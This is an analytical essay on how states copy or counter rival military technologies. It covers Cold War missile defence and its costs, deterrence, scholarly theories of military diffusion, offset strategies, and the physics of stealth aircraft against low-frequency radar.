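Both superpowers tried to defend themselves anyway. In the 1950s the United States built SAGE, a much larger version of the Dowding system, in which about two dozen computer centres combined radar reports and guided fighters and missiles. The army put more than 200 batteries of Nike anti-aircraft missiles around cities and bases. In Sky Shield II, a large exercise in 1961, the defenders would reportedly have stopped no more than a quarter of the attacking bombers.

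Bombers had also adapted. After a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane at about 70,000 feet in May 1960, showing that high altitude was no protection, American crews increasingly trained to fly low, beneath the radar. B-52s also carried missiles they could launch from far outside the defences and the Quail, a small jet decoy that looked like a B-52 on radar. Soviet ICBMs then made much of SAGE irrelevant before it was complete, because a missile could cross the Arctic in half an hour, far faster than any fighter.

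A defender can try to hit an ICBM at three points in its flight. While the engines burn, for three to five minutes, the missile is bright, slow and in one piece. But an interceptor launched from land, sea or air usually has to start within about 500 km of the point where it would hit the missile, and less than a minute after the defender detects the missile's launch. At the end of the flight, the warhead falls through the atmosphere in about a minute, so interceptors can protect only a small area around them.

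In between, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This gives the defender more time, but it also helps the attacker hide the warhead among decoys. With no air to slow light objects down, a balloon made of metal-coated plastic travels alongside a warhead weighing hundreds of kilograms, and the defender's radar and heat sensors have to tell them apart. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon, so that it looks like a decoy. The idea comes from the foil strips that Bomber Command dropped over Hamburg. Those slowed and drifted in the air, but a balloon in space keeps up with the warhead until the last ten seconds or so before impact.

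The attacker can also blind the radar with a nuclear explosion. According to the American Physical Society's panel, a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 km wide, which would weaken and bend radar signals passing through it. The defender might also cause this by hitting a warhead that then explodes.

Putting several warheads on one missile was another counter-countermeasure. The Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow in the 1960s, and American officials cited it as a reason to fit missiles with multiple warheads that could each go to a different target. The Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, entered service in 1970, and Soviet missiles had multiple warheads by the middle of the decade. An attacker with 100 three-warhead missiles could send 300 warheads instead of 100, so the defender needed at least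 three times as many interceptors.

### The price of one more warhead

In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Ronald Reagan, proposed that adding to a missile defence should cost less than adding enough offence to overcome it. Otherwise the attacker could keep ahead for less money, and the defender would spend more each year without becoming less vulnerable.

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the main American defence against ICBMs, does badly on this test. Its 44 interceptors, based in Alaska and California, destroy warheads in space by colliding with them. According to the American Physical Society, each interceptor costs about $70 million, and the operators would fire four or five at every object that might be a warhead. That is $280 million to $350 million per object, while a decoy balloon costs almost nothing. Eleven convincing objects would use up all 44 interceptors, even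 at four each.

Interceptors in orbit could avoid the decoy problem by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases anything. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment most are too far away to reach the missile. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, estimated that stopping ten ICBMs launched together would take 7,800 interceptors, so that twenty would always be close enough to take two shots at each missile (TWZ, *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*). Each satellite would cost $22 million and last about five years.

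If the number of satellites needed rises in proportion to the number of missiles, an eleventh missile would require 780 more satellites, costing about $17 billion, not counting replacements. A new ICBM costs a few hundred million dollars at most, so the defender would pay more than fifty times as much as the attacker.

The cost ratio matters less when the attacker is poor. The American economy is several hundred times the size of North Korea's, so the United States might choose to spend fifty times what twenty North Korean missiles cost to stop them. It would lose a spending race at that ratio against Russia or China.

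Both superpowers accepted a version of this argument in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972. It limited each to two defended areas with no more than 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The United States finished its site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The treaty was meant to stop defences from driving up the number of offensive missiles, but it did not limit those missiles directly, and each side eventually deployed more than 10,000 long-range warheads.

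The United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002. Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official who supports missile defence, explains in *Defending America* that President George W. Bush wanted a limited defence against countries such as North Korea, which the treaty prevented. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the missile threat the programme should address, which opened the way to defences against Russia and China.

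Since then Russia has announced several weapons designed to get past American defences, including a heavy ICBM that can carry many warheads and decoys, a glider that manoeuvres at very high speed, and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. China has tested similar gliders and appears to be building hundreds of missile silos. The American Physical Society's panel regards these as partly a response to the open-ended American missile defence programme. Both countries had other reasons to modernise, so it is hard to say how much smaller their forces would be if the treaty had survived.

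### Retaliation

Copying nuclear weapons gave the Soviet Union the means to retaliate, which neutralised the American advantage without blocking any American weapons. Once each side could destroy the other's cities after being attacked, neither could gain much by attacking.

Deterrence depended on some of the weapons surviving a first strike. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and an enemy destroys 90% of them in a surprise attack. It can still launch 100 in return, the same number that would get through a defence that stopped 90% of a full attack. But if all 1,000 are on a few airfields and the enemy destroys every warhead, the country has no deterrent left.

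In the 1950s American bombers were close to the second case. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute that advised the air force, calculated that a surprise attack could destroy most of the bombers at overseas bases before they took off. The air force moved to bases further away, kept some crews ready to leave within 15 minutes, and put missiles in hardened silos. In November 1960 the navy began patrols with submarines carrying nuclear missiles, which are very hard to destroy in a first strike if the enemy cannot find them. Forces that can absorb an attack and still retaliate have a second-strike capability.

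The Soviet Union took longer to get one. In 1961, when it had only a handful of ICBMs and its bombers were poorly protected, Kennedy's staff studied a surprise attack that might have destroyed nearly all the Soviet weapons able to reach the United States. Nobody could promise that the attack would destroy them all, and hundreds of shorter-range Soviet missiles and bombers could still have hit Western Europe. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and Kennedy was still very anxious to avoid a war.

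Even a small chance of retaliation deterred a good deal, but it left the weaker side nervous and tempted to fire early. Submarines, silos and mobile launchers made retaliation much more certain, which is why people debating a decisive lead in AI care whether AI could find these weapons.

Survivability also explains why an imperfect missile defence can alarm an opponent. A defence that stops 90% of warheads is close to useless against a full attack of 1,000, because 100 would get through. But if a surprise attack had already destroyed 900 of the warheads, the same defence would let through only ten of the remaining 100, assuming it worked that well after the fighting had started. Some leaders might find ten acceptable, so the country facing such a defence can't be sure its surviving warheads would deter an attack, and it has reason to build more.

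### Has missile defence improved?

Supporters of missile defence think this pessimism is out of date. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) said that the United States could now build a comprehensive defence if it chose to.

Their best evidence comes from the Middle East. Collins (2026), the general who directs the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told a House subcommittee that American, Israeli and partner defences had defeated Iran's large attacks in 2024, June 2025 and March 2026 and saved thousands of lives. His agency developed many of the systems, and early claims of success have been wrong before. After the 1991 Gulf War, a House committee found little evidence that Patriot missiles had hit more than a few of Iraq's Scuds.

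Missile defenses have improved since then, though. The American Physical Society's panel estimated that during Iran's April 2024 attack, defenders intercepted 60 to 80% of the ballistic missiles that had not failed on their own. About ten hit their targets and did little damage, because the warheads were conventional and the main targets were air bases. Ten nuclear warheads on cities would have been a catastrophe. An ICBM warhead is also more than twice as fast as those missiles, and some of the interceptors used against Iran work inside the atmosphere, where balloon decoys fall behind the warheads.

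The record against long-range missiles is weaker. GMD hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. It first hit an ICBM-class target in May 2017, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. In the successful tests, the target was sunlit against a dark sky. In those tests with decoys, the testers made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. GMD has never been tested against several missiles at once.

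The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, is more positive. Its *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, which covers the 2025 fiscal year, credits GMD with a demonstrated ability to defend the United States against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The physicists conclude that no American system has been shown to work against realistic ICBM threats. The two findings differ mostly because DOT&E's is limited to simple countermeasures. It is reassuring if North Korea's decoys are crude, but not if the country can make decent balloon decoys. American intelligence expected as early as 1999 that new missile powers would have such countermeasures by the time they tested ICBMs.

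DOT&E also warned that enemy missiles were developing faster than the targets and models used to test against them. It listed no live GMD interception that year. In June 2025 a new radar in Alaska tracked a realistic ICBM target, but GMD only simulated the interception.

Even small attacks would strain the present force. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, October 2026) describes several that planners worry about. Lamb and Grego also led the American Physical Society's study, so the two works are not independent. The figures in the last column are based on four interceptors per warhead and no decoys.

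| Attack | Missiles | Warheads | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile launched by accident | 1 | 5 to 10 | 20 to 40 |
| Limited strike by Russia or China to force concessions | 12 | 60 | 240 |
| Unauthorised launch by one Russian submarine | 16 | About 100 | About 400 |

GMD's 44 interceptors might be enough for the accident, with four fired at each of the ten warheads. If each interceptor succeeded at the 55% rate of the tests, and the failures were unrelated, four would stop a given warhead 96% of the time, and the system would stop all ten about two times in three. A design flaw common to all the interceptors would make those odds much worse.

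A replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, will carry several of the devices that collide with warheads, so each rocket can attack several objects. Novelly reported in August 2026 that the program had made progress after an 18-month delay caused by motor problems (*ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*). The Pentagon has estimated that 31 interceptors, including those for testing, will cost $18 billion.

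The larger American plan is Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025 to protect the whole country from every kind of missile, including those of Russia and China. He said it would cost $175 billion and take three years. By 2026 the official estimate was $185 billion, with completion in 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO)'s *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) put the cost of a system matching Trump's order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or $448 billion without the interceptors in orbit. The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, says CBO did not price the system he is building. CBO agrees, because the Pentagon has kept most of the design secret. Guetlein has also told Congress that he will not produce the orbiting interceptors if they are unaffordable.

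The programme's leaders now plan to defend first against a nuclear strike on American leaders or an attack by a country like North Korea. At a Senate hearing on 29 September 2026, Trachtenberg suggested building the system in stages, according to MeriTalk's *Sen King*. On the original aim, CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm even the $1.2 trillion version with the nuclear forces they already have.

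## 1979 to 2019: theories of when states copy and when they counter

Britain and Germany responded to the bomber mainly with radar, while the Soviet Union responded to the atomic bomb mainly by building its own. Since the late 1970s, political scientists and strategists have tried to explain why states copy some weapons and counter others. They disagree most about how easy copying is.

### Copying to survive

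The best-known argument for copying comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from each other, so each must defend itself, and one that fights with outdated methods risks losing territory or its independence. Waltz therefore expected the main rivals to copy whichever state was strongest and most inventive. Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999), in *Predicting Military Innovation*, quote his conclusion that weapons and even strategies "begin to look much the same the world over".

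The Soviet bomb fits Waltz's theory well. So do the armies of 1914, when every European great power except Britain had mass conscription, trained reserves and a general staff, much as Prussia did. But the pressure Waltz described falls on every state, so it can't explain why one state copies and another counters.

João Resende-Santos tested the idea outside the great powers in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), which follows Argentina, Brazil and Chile as they rebuilt their armies on European lines from the 1880s onwards. Chile, which was threatened by its neighbours rather than by Germany, hired a German officer, Emil Körner, in 1885, after Prussia's quick defeat of France in 1870–71. Argentina, worried by Chile, then turned to German instructors too. Brazil was under less pressure and reformed later, with a French mission that arrived after France had won in 1918. On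 this evidence, states copy whoever has the best recent record in war, and copy sooner when their neighbours threaten them.

Colin Elman's dissertation, *The Logic of Emulation* (1999), treated copying as one of several responses a threatened state might choose. Isaacson and his colleagues at RAND added money as a factor in that choice, expecting a state with far fewer resources than its rival to look for an asymmetric response. In one of their cases, North Vietnam's army used Maoist infantry tactics that were no longer new in the 1960s, but used them so well that American airpower and armour were relatively ineffective. The study's three cases were all successes, though, so they don't show how often poor states try something similar and fail.

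### Success attracts a response

In *Strategy: The Logic of War and Peace* (1987), Edward Luttwak argued that the better a weapon works, the more effort opponents put into defeating it. A mediocre weapon may stay useful for longer because nobody bothers to counter it.

The October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours shows how this happens. In the first days, Egyptian infantry destroyed many Israeli tanks with Soviet Sagger missiles, which could destroy a tank three kilometres away. But a Sagger flew at only about 120 metres a second, and the soldier who fired it had to steer it by hand the whole way, which took 25 seconds at full range. Israeli crews learned to shoot at the launch point, which spoiled the soldier's aim even when they missed him. Isaacson and colleagues note that over the rest of the decade Israel moved to full combined arms, in which tanks fight alongside infantry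 and artillery.

If Luttwak is right, a leading state should think hard before showing what its best weapon can do. Britain reasoned this way when it held back its foil strips for fifteen months.

Luttwak's argument is much better at predicting that opponents will try than whether they will succeed. Few weapons have drawn more effort to counter them than the long-range nuclear missile, yet after seventy years no defence can stop a large attack. Matthew Tattar, of the US Naval War College, goes further. According to The Signal's *Anything you can do* (2025), he argues that militaries copy and counter new technology so quickly that being first soon stops mattering. That fits poison gas and drones better than aircraft carriers, in which the United States has led for eighty years.

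### Money and organisation

In *Systemic Effects of Military Innovation and Diffusion* (1999), Emily Goldman and Richard Andres asked how the spread of an innovation affects the balance of power. They expected computers and software to spread faster than industrial weapons had, because they need less capital and no huge industrial base. Goldman also thought military hardware in general was often easy to acquire.

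If so, the difficulty must lie in using it. The usual example is Iraq, which in 1990 owned modern tanks, attack helicopters, drones and night-vision equipment. Many people expected it to inflict heavy casualties on the American-led coalition. But its army trained little at night, maintained its equipment badly and had poor intelligence, and it lost the ground war in about a hundred hours.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz built this into a fuller theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that who adopts an innovation depends on how much money it requires and how far a military has to change its recruiting, training and operations. The money required depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. A state's adoption capacity is the money and organisational change it can muster.

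A state that faces a rival's innovation can adopt it, counter it, ally with a state that has it, or become neutral. Horowitz's theory uses the two requirements to predict which option the state will choose.

| Money needed | Organisational change needed | Who should adopt | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very few states | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Rich states | Nuclear weapons |
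| Low | High | Young or flexible organisations | Suicide bombing |
| Low | Low | Almost anyone | Simple gas masks |

The first three examples are his, and the last is only an illustration.

Carriers are his clearest case of both barriers at once. A new American carrier costs around $13 billion without its aircraft. Launching and landing jets on a moving deck also takes years of practice, and a state that bought a carrier would still have most of that learning to do. Mistakes kill people, and the US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in 1954 alone, during the change from propellers to jets.

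So most navies have looked for alternatives to carriers. A *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* quotes Horowitz's finding that far more states now prefer to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles than to copy them. For $13 billion, a navy could buy about 26 diesel-electric submarines at $500 million each. Other states have allied with the United States or given up competing at sea.

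The battleship case was different. *Dreadnought* (1906) was too expensive for most countries, but a navy that already ran battleships could adopt the design without major reorganization. It also made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's. If Britain had had 40 old battleships and Germany 20, a new ship that made all 60 nearly worthless would have cut Britain's lead from 20 ships to one. Horowitz points out that this obsolescence helped newer naval powers such as Germany, which had fewer old ships to replace or abandon.

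Smaller and poorer navies could use torpedo boats and submarines against battleships instead of building their own. France was early with both, and between 1850 and 1880 its navy had also been first with shell guns and an ironclad warship. In *Power and Arms*, Larsen (2018) follows Horowitz in arguing that France gained little from being first, because disputes within the navy kept it from building a strategy around the new ships. This barrier was organisational, and money would not have removed it.

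One worry about this theory is that organisational flexibility is much easier to see afterwards. The theory becomes circular if a navy is judged flexible or rigid by whether it adopted carriers. Horowitz therefore needed a measure he could take in advance, and for terrorist groups he used age. Old groups should have settled habits and leaders with something to lose, so they should be slower to take up suicide bombing. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never took it up, while al-Qaeda did.

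Andrea and Mauro Gilli did not think Horowitz's statistics showed this. In *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), they objected that his analysis of 233 groups counted each group's age from its founding to 2006, whether or not it still existed, so a group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year was recorded as 23 years old. They also objected that 18 of the 41 groups that used suicide bombing formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many of those may have formed in order to use suicide bombing.

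Horowitz replied that what mattered was whether a group formed before or after suicide bombing appeared in the early 1980s. The Gillis answered that this measures how much suicide bombing a group had seen, which is weak evidence of how rigid it was. They also complained that he treated every group that didn't use the tactic as unable to, when some may not have wanted to. When they added a measure of how heavily armoured the enemy's army was, as a sign that ordinary attacks would be hard, the effect of a group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz reasonably objected that armour is a poor measure, since most suicide bombers attack fixed targets such as police stations, and the Gillis conceded that it was imperfect.

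This damaged one test of the theory more than the theory itself. The Gillis accept that organisation affects how military innovations spread, and had found that it held back the spread of drones. The disagreement over whether non-adopters were unwilling or unable is more important, because it applies to states too. Sweden, for example, could have built nuclear weapons but decided not to.

### When the blueprint isn't enough

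In their article on China, the Gillis disputed an assumption that Waltz, Goldman and Horowitz had more or less shared, that copying the hardware is the easy part. Horowitz had written that it isn't difficult to copy specific technologies. The Gillis replied that this was true in 1906 but is no longer true of the most advanced weapons.

Their reason is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two components might interfere. An aircraft with 300 has about 45,000 possible pairs, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs never meet, but engineers still have to find the ones that do. Software has also grown, from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

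Copying such a machine requires what the Gillis call absorptive capacity: the laboratories, test ranges, machine tools and experienced people that let a country use foreign knowledge. In the early twentieth century a country could borrow most of this from civilian industry, but today much of it has no civilian use. The Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

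Much of the knowledge is also tacit, so nobody has written it down and perhaps nobody could. The United States had this problem with a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, which it had made in the 1980s. By the time it needed more, most of the people who knew how to make it had left and few records remained. According to Gilli and Gilli, making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. A foreign country working from stolen drawings would probably find such a material even harder to make.

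They tested the argument by comparing Germany's copy of *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. They chose China because copying should have been easier for it. Its economy grew by 3,092% between 1991 and 2017, against 88% for Germany between 1890 and 1916, and its military spending rose about tenfold while Germany's doubled. China also had foreign investment and cyber espionage. The basic science was public too. The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that in 1962 a Soviet physicist published the key explanation of how to reduce radar reflections.

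Germany matched Britain's *Dreadnought* in three to five years. The Gillis report that at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit, so the two fleets shot about equally well. China's stealth fighter was still inferior to the American one twenty years after China's programme began.

These two cases differ in more than complexity. Germany had a steel industry that was in some ways better than Britain's, and no one was trying very hard to keep turbines away from it. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that export controls and patent law also slow China down, and that the legal arms trade may spread technology better than spying does. If so, some of China's delay comes from Western policy, which is much easier to change than complexity.

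A rival that copies a fighter may not need to match its quality if it builds enough slightly worse ones. The Strategist's *The ephemeral offset strategy* (2016) judged that Chinese and Russian stealth fighters wouldn't match the F-22 but would probably beat older Western aircraft, which most air forces still flew. The title of a 19FortyFive article, *China’s J-20 And J-35A Stealth Fighters Don’t Have To Beat The F-22* (2026), makes the same point.

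The argument with Horowitz resumed in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues 2019), in the journal International Security. The two positions are more compatible than the dispute suggests. For a simple weapon, the hard part is learning to use it, as Horowitz says. For a very complex one, a rival must first manage to build it, which is the difficulty the Gillis emphasize, and then learn to use it. In *Imitation, innovation, disruption* (Gilli and Gilli 2019), a brief for NATO, the Gillis limit their claim, saying that copying has become harder especially for ships and aircraft meant to operate against capable opponents. Goldman and Andres's prediction about software may hold where the software isn't tied to such a machine.

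Some evidence suggests that China has run into both barriers. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes an analysis in which the US Air Force concluded that China had put too much weight on stealth technology, when American success came from combining stealth with everything else in an air campaign. The Air Force is not a neutral judge of its own performance, but its conclusion is what Horowitz would expect.

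### Offsets: counters with a budget

Most counters in the Second World War were hurried replies to what the enemy had just done. An offset is slower, and a state may plan one over decades.

The United States twice tried to offset the Soviet Union's advantage in numbers. CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), by Robert Work and Greg Grant, describes the first attempt. President Eisenhower refused to pay for an army as large as the Soviet one, and instead gave a smaller force rockets and artillery with low-yield atomic warheads. By the early 1970s the Soviet nuclear arsenal was as powerful as the American one, and using atomic shells on a battlefield risked a full nuclear war. The first offset ended because the Soviet Union copied it.

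The second began in the mid-1970s, when Pentagon studies recommended non-nuclear weapons accurate enough to hit almost every time. The plan was to destroy Soviet tanks while they were still far behind the front. In a programme called Assault Breaker, an aircraft's radar found the tanks, a ground station turned the radar data into targets, and missiles released small guided weapons over the tanks. A small-scale demonstration worked in 1982. According to Work and Grant, Soviet generals concluded that such weapons could do the work of tactical nuclear ones.

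Nobody knows whether the second offset would have stopped a Soviet invasion, because it was never tested against one. It helped to rout Iraq in 1991, though only 8% of the weapons American forces used there were guided. Work and Grant credit it with giving the United States more than twenty years of superiority over regional opponents. Work was not a disinterested judge, since he had led the Pentagon's attempt at a third offset as deputy defence secretary.

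A system like this is vulnerable because every part has to work. If the sensor finds the target 90% of the time, the network passes on the right location 90% of the time, and the missile hits 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 73% of the time. An enemy who jams the network so that it works only 20% of the time cuts the success rate to 16% without damaging any missiles or aircraft.

China's planners drew much the same conclusion. In 1996, after China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, the United States sent two carrier groups to the area, and the Chinese military couldn't track them. Work and Grant argue that China then set out to offset American technology in three phases. It would first compete from behind, then reach rough equality, and finally pull ahead. China's military spending rose by at least 620% in real terms between 1996 and 2015. Its main lines of effort included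 espionage to acquire comparable weapons and what Chinese strategists call systems destruction warfare, which means crippling the command, communications and intelligence that connect American sensors to American weapons.

Work and Grant infer the plan from what China bought and from its military writings, and they admit that Chinese strategists don't describe their aims this way. The plan may look more coherent in hindsight than it did to officials in Beijing at the time.

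China's long-range missiles are the best-known result. A 2022 NDU Press publication judged that the DF-21 and DF-26 could now sink carriers that came as close to China as the two in 1996 did. Nobody has fired one at a carrier in war, and The Strategist called the threat credible but unproven. A carrier at 30 knots moves about 14 km during a missile's quarter-hour flight, so China needs its own network of satellites, radars and communications to track it. China therefore had to copy part of what made American precision weapons work in order to counter the carrier.

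### Why a weaker state might copy anyway

If counters are cheaper, China's own aircraft carriers are odd. Liou and colleagues took this as their puzzle, and found earlier weak states, two of them in the Cold War, that also imitated a stronger rival when they might have invented something disruptive. China-US Focus' *Why We Should Worry About China’s Relative Backwardness in Military Technology* (2017) quotes the three conditions they give for this:

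- Innovating costs more than imitating.
- The state has little information about whether the alternatives would work.
- The risk of failing to copy the rival seems worse than the possible gain from a new and uncertain technology.

The middle condition is easy to overlook. An admiral who asks for a carrier can point to eighty years of other countries' carriers, but one who asks for something nobody has used in battle is asking the government to risk the navy on a guess.

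An article in China-US Focus argues that all three conditions apply to China, and connects them to what the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the advantages of backwardness. A latecomer can avoid the pioneer's mistakes and spend less. The article suggests that the United States let China lead in some expensive fields and then copy it.

That would be good advice only if copying is cheap. If the Gillis are right about complexity, copying the most advanced weapons now costs about as much as inventing them, and the first condition often fails. The other two conditions could still lead a cautious government to copy, perhaps badly and at great expense.

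The Gillis point out that states also copy a weapon simply because they need the same capability. A state that wants to send aircraft across an ocean needs carriers or bases, and anti-ship missiles cannot substitute for them.

### The prediction they share

Together, these writers imply that rivals tend to counter a capability that is costly and complex and has an exposed weak point, and to copy one that is cheap or does something nothing else can do.

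Horowitz and the Gillis argue that cost and complexity make copying slow. Luttwak expects rivals to work on countering an advantage, and a weak point gives them a target. Suppose a perfect copy costs $100 billion and closes the whole gap, while a counter costs $5 billion and closes half of it. The counter closes ten times as much of the gap per dollar, so a sensible rival starts with it. If no counter exists, or if only a copy gives the rival what it wants, the rival has to pay the $100 billion or find an ally.

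Bombers fit the rule fairly well, because they reflected radio waves and defenders used radar to exploit that. But Germany, Britain and the United States also built bombers, so they both copied and countered. The rule's prediction also depends on what engineers know at the time. In 1932 nobody could have named the weak point, because radar didn't exist, so anyone applying the rule would have predicted that states would copy the bomber and threaten retaliation, as Baldwin recommended. By 1936 the same rule would have led to a different prediction, so a leader may not learn that it has a weak point until someone finds it.

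The Soviet Union copied nuclear weapons within about four years. They were costly and, for the 1940s, extremely complex, so the first half of the rule would suggest a counter, but there was nothing like radar to exploit, and nothing else could do what they did. Until the Soviet Union had its own bomb, its army partly offset the American advantage because it could threaten Western Europe whatever happened to Moscow.

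Eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons, although Japan, Germany and several others could have built them. Horowitz argues that many states didn't build them because they rely on American protection and accept the obligations that come with an alliance. An ally's bomb is a kind of substitute, so nuclear weapons are irreplaceable only for a state without a nuclear-armed ally to protect it.

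He also observes that even a crude nuclear weapon is enormously powerful, which helps to explain why complexity delayed the Soviet Union so little. Copying is much easier when a poor copy will do, and the first Soviet bomb didn't have to be as good as the American one. A stealth fighter, by contrast, may be shot down before it sees anything if it is slightly easier to detect than its opponent.

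## 1983 to 2026: stealth aircraft and low-frequency radar

Westra (2009), in *Radar versus Stealth*, counts 190 American aircraft that North Vietnam shot down with Soviet missiles designed in the 1950s. American crews jammed and attacked the radars that guided the missiles, but this gave them only temporary control of parts of the sky. In the 1970s, engineers at the aircraft maker Lockheed tried instead to build an aircraft that radar could barely detect.

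The F-117, a small stealth bomber, entered service in 1983. In the 1991 Gulf War it attacked Iraq's most heavily defended targets without loss, while Iraqi guns and missiles brought down 32 aircraft of other types. Stealth may not fully explain this, because the F-117s flew only at night, when gunners who aimed by eye could not see them.

### How an aircraft hides

A radar detects an aircraft when enough of the energy it sends out comes back. Radar cross-section measures how strongly an object reflects that energy by comparing it with a metal ball. An aircraft with a radar cross-section of 1 square metre returns as much energy as a ball about 1.1 metres across. The figure depends little on the aircraft's real size, and it changes with the viewing angle. *RF Stealth (Or Low Observable) and Counter-RF Stealth Technologies* (Cadirci, 2009) gives the example of an aircraft with a radar cross-section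 of 25 m² from the front and 400 m² from the side.

Designers reduce the cross-section mainly through the aircraft's shape. A flat panel acts like a mirror. A one-square-metre panel directly facing a radar that uses 3 cm waves has a cross-section of about 14,000 m², but if it tilts a few degrees, it reflects nearly all the energy away from the radar. The F-117's surface consisted almost entirely of tilted panels. Later aircraft have smooth curves, with edges aligned so that the strongest reflections leave in only a few directions. Stealth aircraft also carry their bombs inside, and the F-117 had a fine mesh over its engine intakes to hide the spinning blades.

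Coatings absorb some of the radar energy that the aircraft's shape doesn't deflect. The simplest kind has a thin sheet a quarter of a wavelength above the metal skin. Some of the wave reflects off the sheet and the rest off the metal. The second part has travelled half a wavelength further, so its peaks meet the troughs of the first and the two cancel.

Reducing an aircraft's radar cross-section shortens the range at which radar can detect it by less than one might expect. A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft, so at twice the distance a quarter as much energy hits it. The echo spreads out on the way back too, which cuts the energy to a quarter again. An echo from twice as far away is therefore 16 times weaker, and the maximum detection range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section. Designers have to cut the cross-section by a factor of 16 to halve the range.

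For a radar that can detect a 10 m² aircraft at 200 km, the rule gives these figures:

| Radar cross-section | Metal ball that matches it | Detection range | Warning if the aircraft flies at 900 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m² | 3.6 m across | 200 km | 13 minutes |
| 1 m² | 1.1 m | 112 km | 7.5 minutes |
| 0.1 m² | 36 cm | 63 km | 4 minutes |
| 0.01 m² | 11 cm | 36 km | 2.4 minutes |
| 0.001 m² | 3.6 cm | 20 km | 1.3 minutes |

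Cutting an aircraft's radar cross-section a thousandfold, from 10 m² to 0.01 m², reduces the range at which a radar can detect it from 200 km to about 36 km. The area the radar covers shrinks to about a thirtieth, so the defender would need about thirty times as many radars to watch the same territory. If the stations are 300 km apart, their coverage overlaps against ordinary aircraft, but a stealth aircraft can fly through a gap about 230 km wide.

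The real radar cross-sections are secret, but Cadirci repeats an estimate of about 0.001 m² for the best stealth aircraft. Under the fourth-root rule, a defender relying on power alone would need a thousand times as much energy to get back to 200 km against the 0.01 m² aircraft. A more sensitive receiver helps, but it also picks up more clutter and false targets.

### Why metre-long waves weaken stealth

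Most radars that guide missiles use waves a few centimetres long, and designers shape stealth aircraft to defeat those radars. Radars with much longer waves are older than stealth. Chain Home used waves more than ten metres long, and many countries still use waves of a metre or two for early warning.

Tilted panels work badly against low-frequency radar because longer waves spread more when reflected. The width of the reflected beam is roughly the distance from the panel multiplied by the wavelength and divided by the panel's width. At 100 km, a 3 m panel reflects 3 cm waves in a beam about 1 km wide and 2 m waves in a beam about 67 km wide. Tilting the panel by ten degrees sends the narrow beam well clear of the radar, but the wide beam spreads so far that the radar still catches a good part of it.

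Resonance further strengthens the echo from any part of an aircraft that is about half a wavelength long, as it did with Bomber Command's foil strips. Waves of a metre or two resonate with fins and wingtips. Waypoint, a hobby magazine for naval wargamers, notes that some radars bounce 30 m waves off the upper atmosphere to find aircraft beyond the horizon, and that an aircraft's shape hardly affects how well they detect it.

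Coatings fail against low-frequency radar because they generally need to be about a quarter of a wavelength thick. That is less than a centimetre for a 3 cm wave but half a metre for a 2 m wave, and no aircraft can carry a skin that thick. Some materials work at less than a quarter of a wavelength, but the reduction is too small to solve the problem.

Low-frequency radar is less effective against large stealth aircraft. The American B-2 bomber is 52 m across and has no upright fins, so few of its parts are close in size to a 2 m radar wave.

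Long waves also make a radar imprecise, because its beam spreads by the same rule as a reflection, with the antenna in place of the panel. A 10 m wide antenna sending 2 m waves produces a beam a fifth as wide as the distance it has travelled, or about 20 km wide at 100 km. With 3 cm waves, the beam would be 0.3 km wide at that distance. Making it that narrow with 2 m waves would require an antenna nearly 700 m wide.

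Radars can usually find the middle of the beam to within about a tenth of its width, which reduces the error to about 2 km. In The National Interest's *Can Russia’s Sunflower Radar Track Stealth Fighters?*, a former American electronic-warfare officer gives a similar figure, saying that early low-frequency radars placed a target to within about 10,000 feet, or 3 km. But a missile's warhead has to burst within tens of metres of the aircraft.

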